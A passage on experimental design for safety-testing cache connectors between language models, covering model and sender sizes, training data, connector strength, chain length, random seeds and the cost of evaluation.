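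Tests should include models of different sizes because an effect can reverse from one size to another. With Qwen3-4B, a message from another question lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 6.17 points, but with Qwen3-8B it raised accuracy by 3.96. Tests should also vary the sender's size separately. Wu and colleagues found that replacing a 0.6-billion-weight sender with an 8-billion-weight one raised accuracy from 46% to 78% with their connector. Across a similar range of senders, accuracy with Cache-to-Cache rose by only 3.54 points. A larger sender might therefore affect refusals strongly in one design and hardly at all in another.

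A builder could vary the training data by training the same connector for the same number of steps on mathematics, general instructions, ordinary chat and a mixture that includes refusals. The builder should also test several connector strengths, such as different values of the share α in a blend, up to the point where accuracy collapses. If harmful compliance rises steadily with strength, the connector is probably the cause. The number of connectors also matters because errors can accumulate. Baser and colleagues point out that in a chain of models, each connector after the first translates a cache that has already been translated.

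Testing every combination of three sizes, four kinds of data, four strengths and three numbers of connectors would take 144 systems. Changing one factor at a time from a standard design takes 11, but it can miss harm that occurs only when two factors are combined. The safety tests themselves are quick; Potraghloo and colleagues report that generating and judging answers to 1,416 requests takes minutes on one graphics processor.

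Evaluators should also train each system several times with different random seeds. Testing one connector on more requests makes its result more precise, but doesn't show whether another connector trained the same way would pass. If ten connectors trained with different seeds all passed, the failure rate among such connectors could still be as high as 26%, by the same calculation used for the 300 requests.
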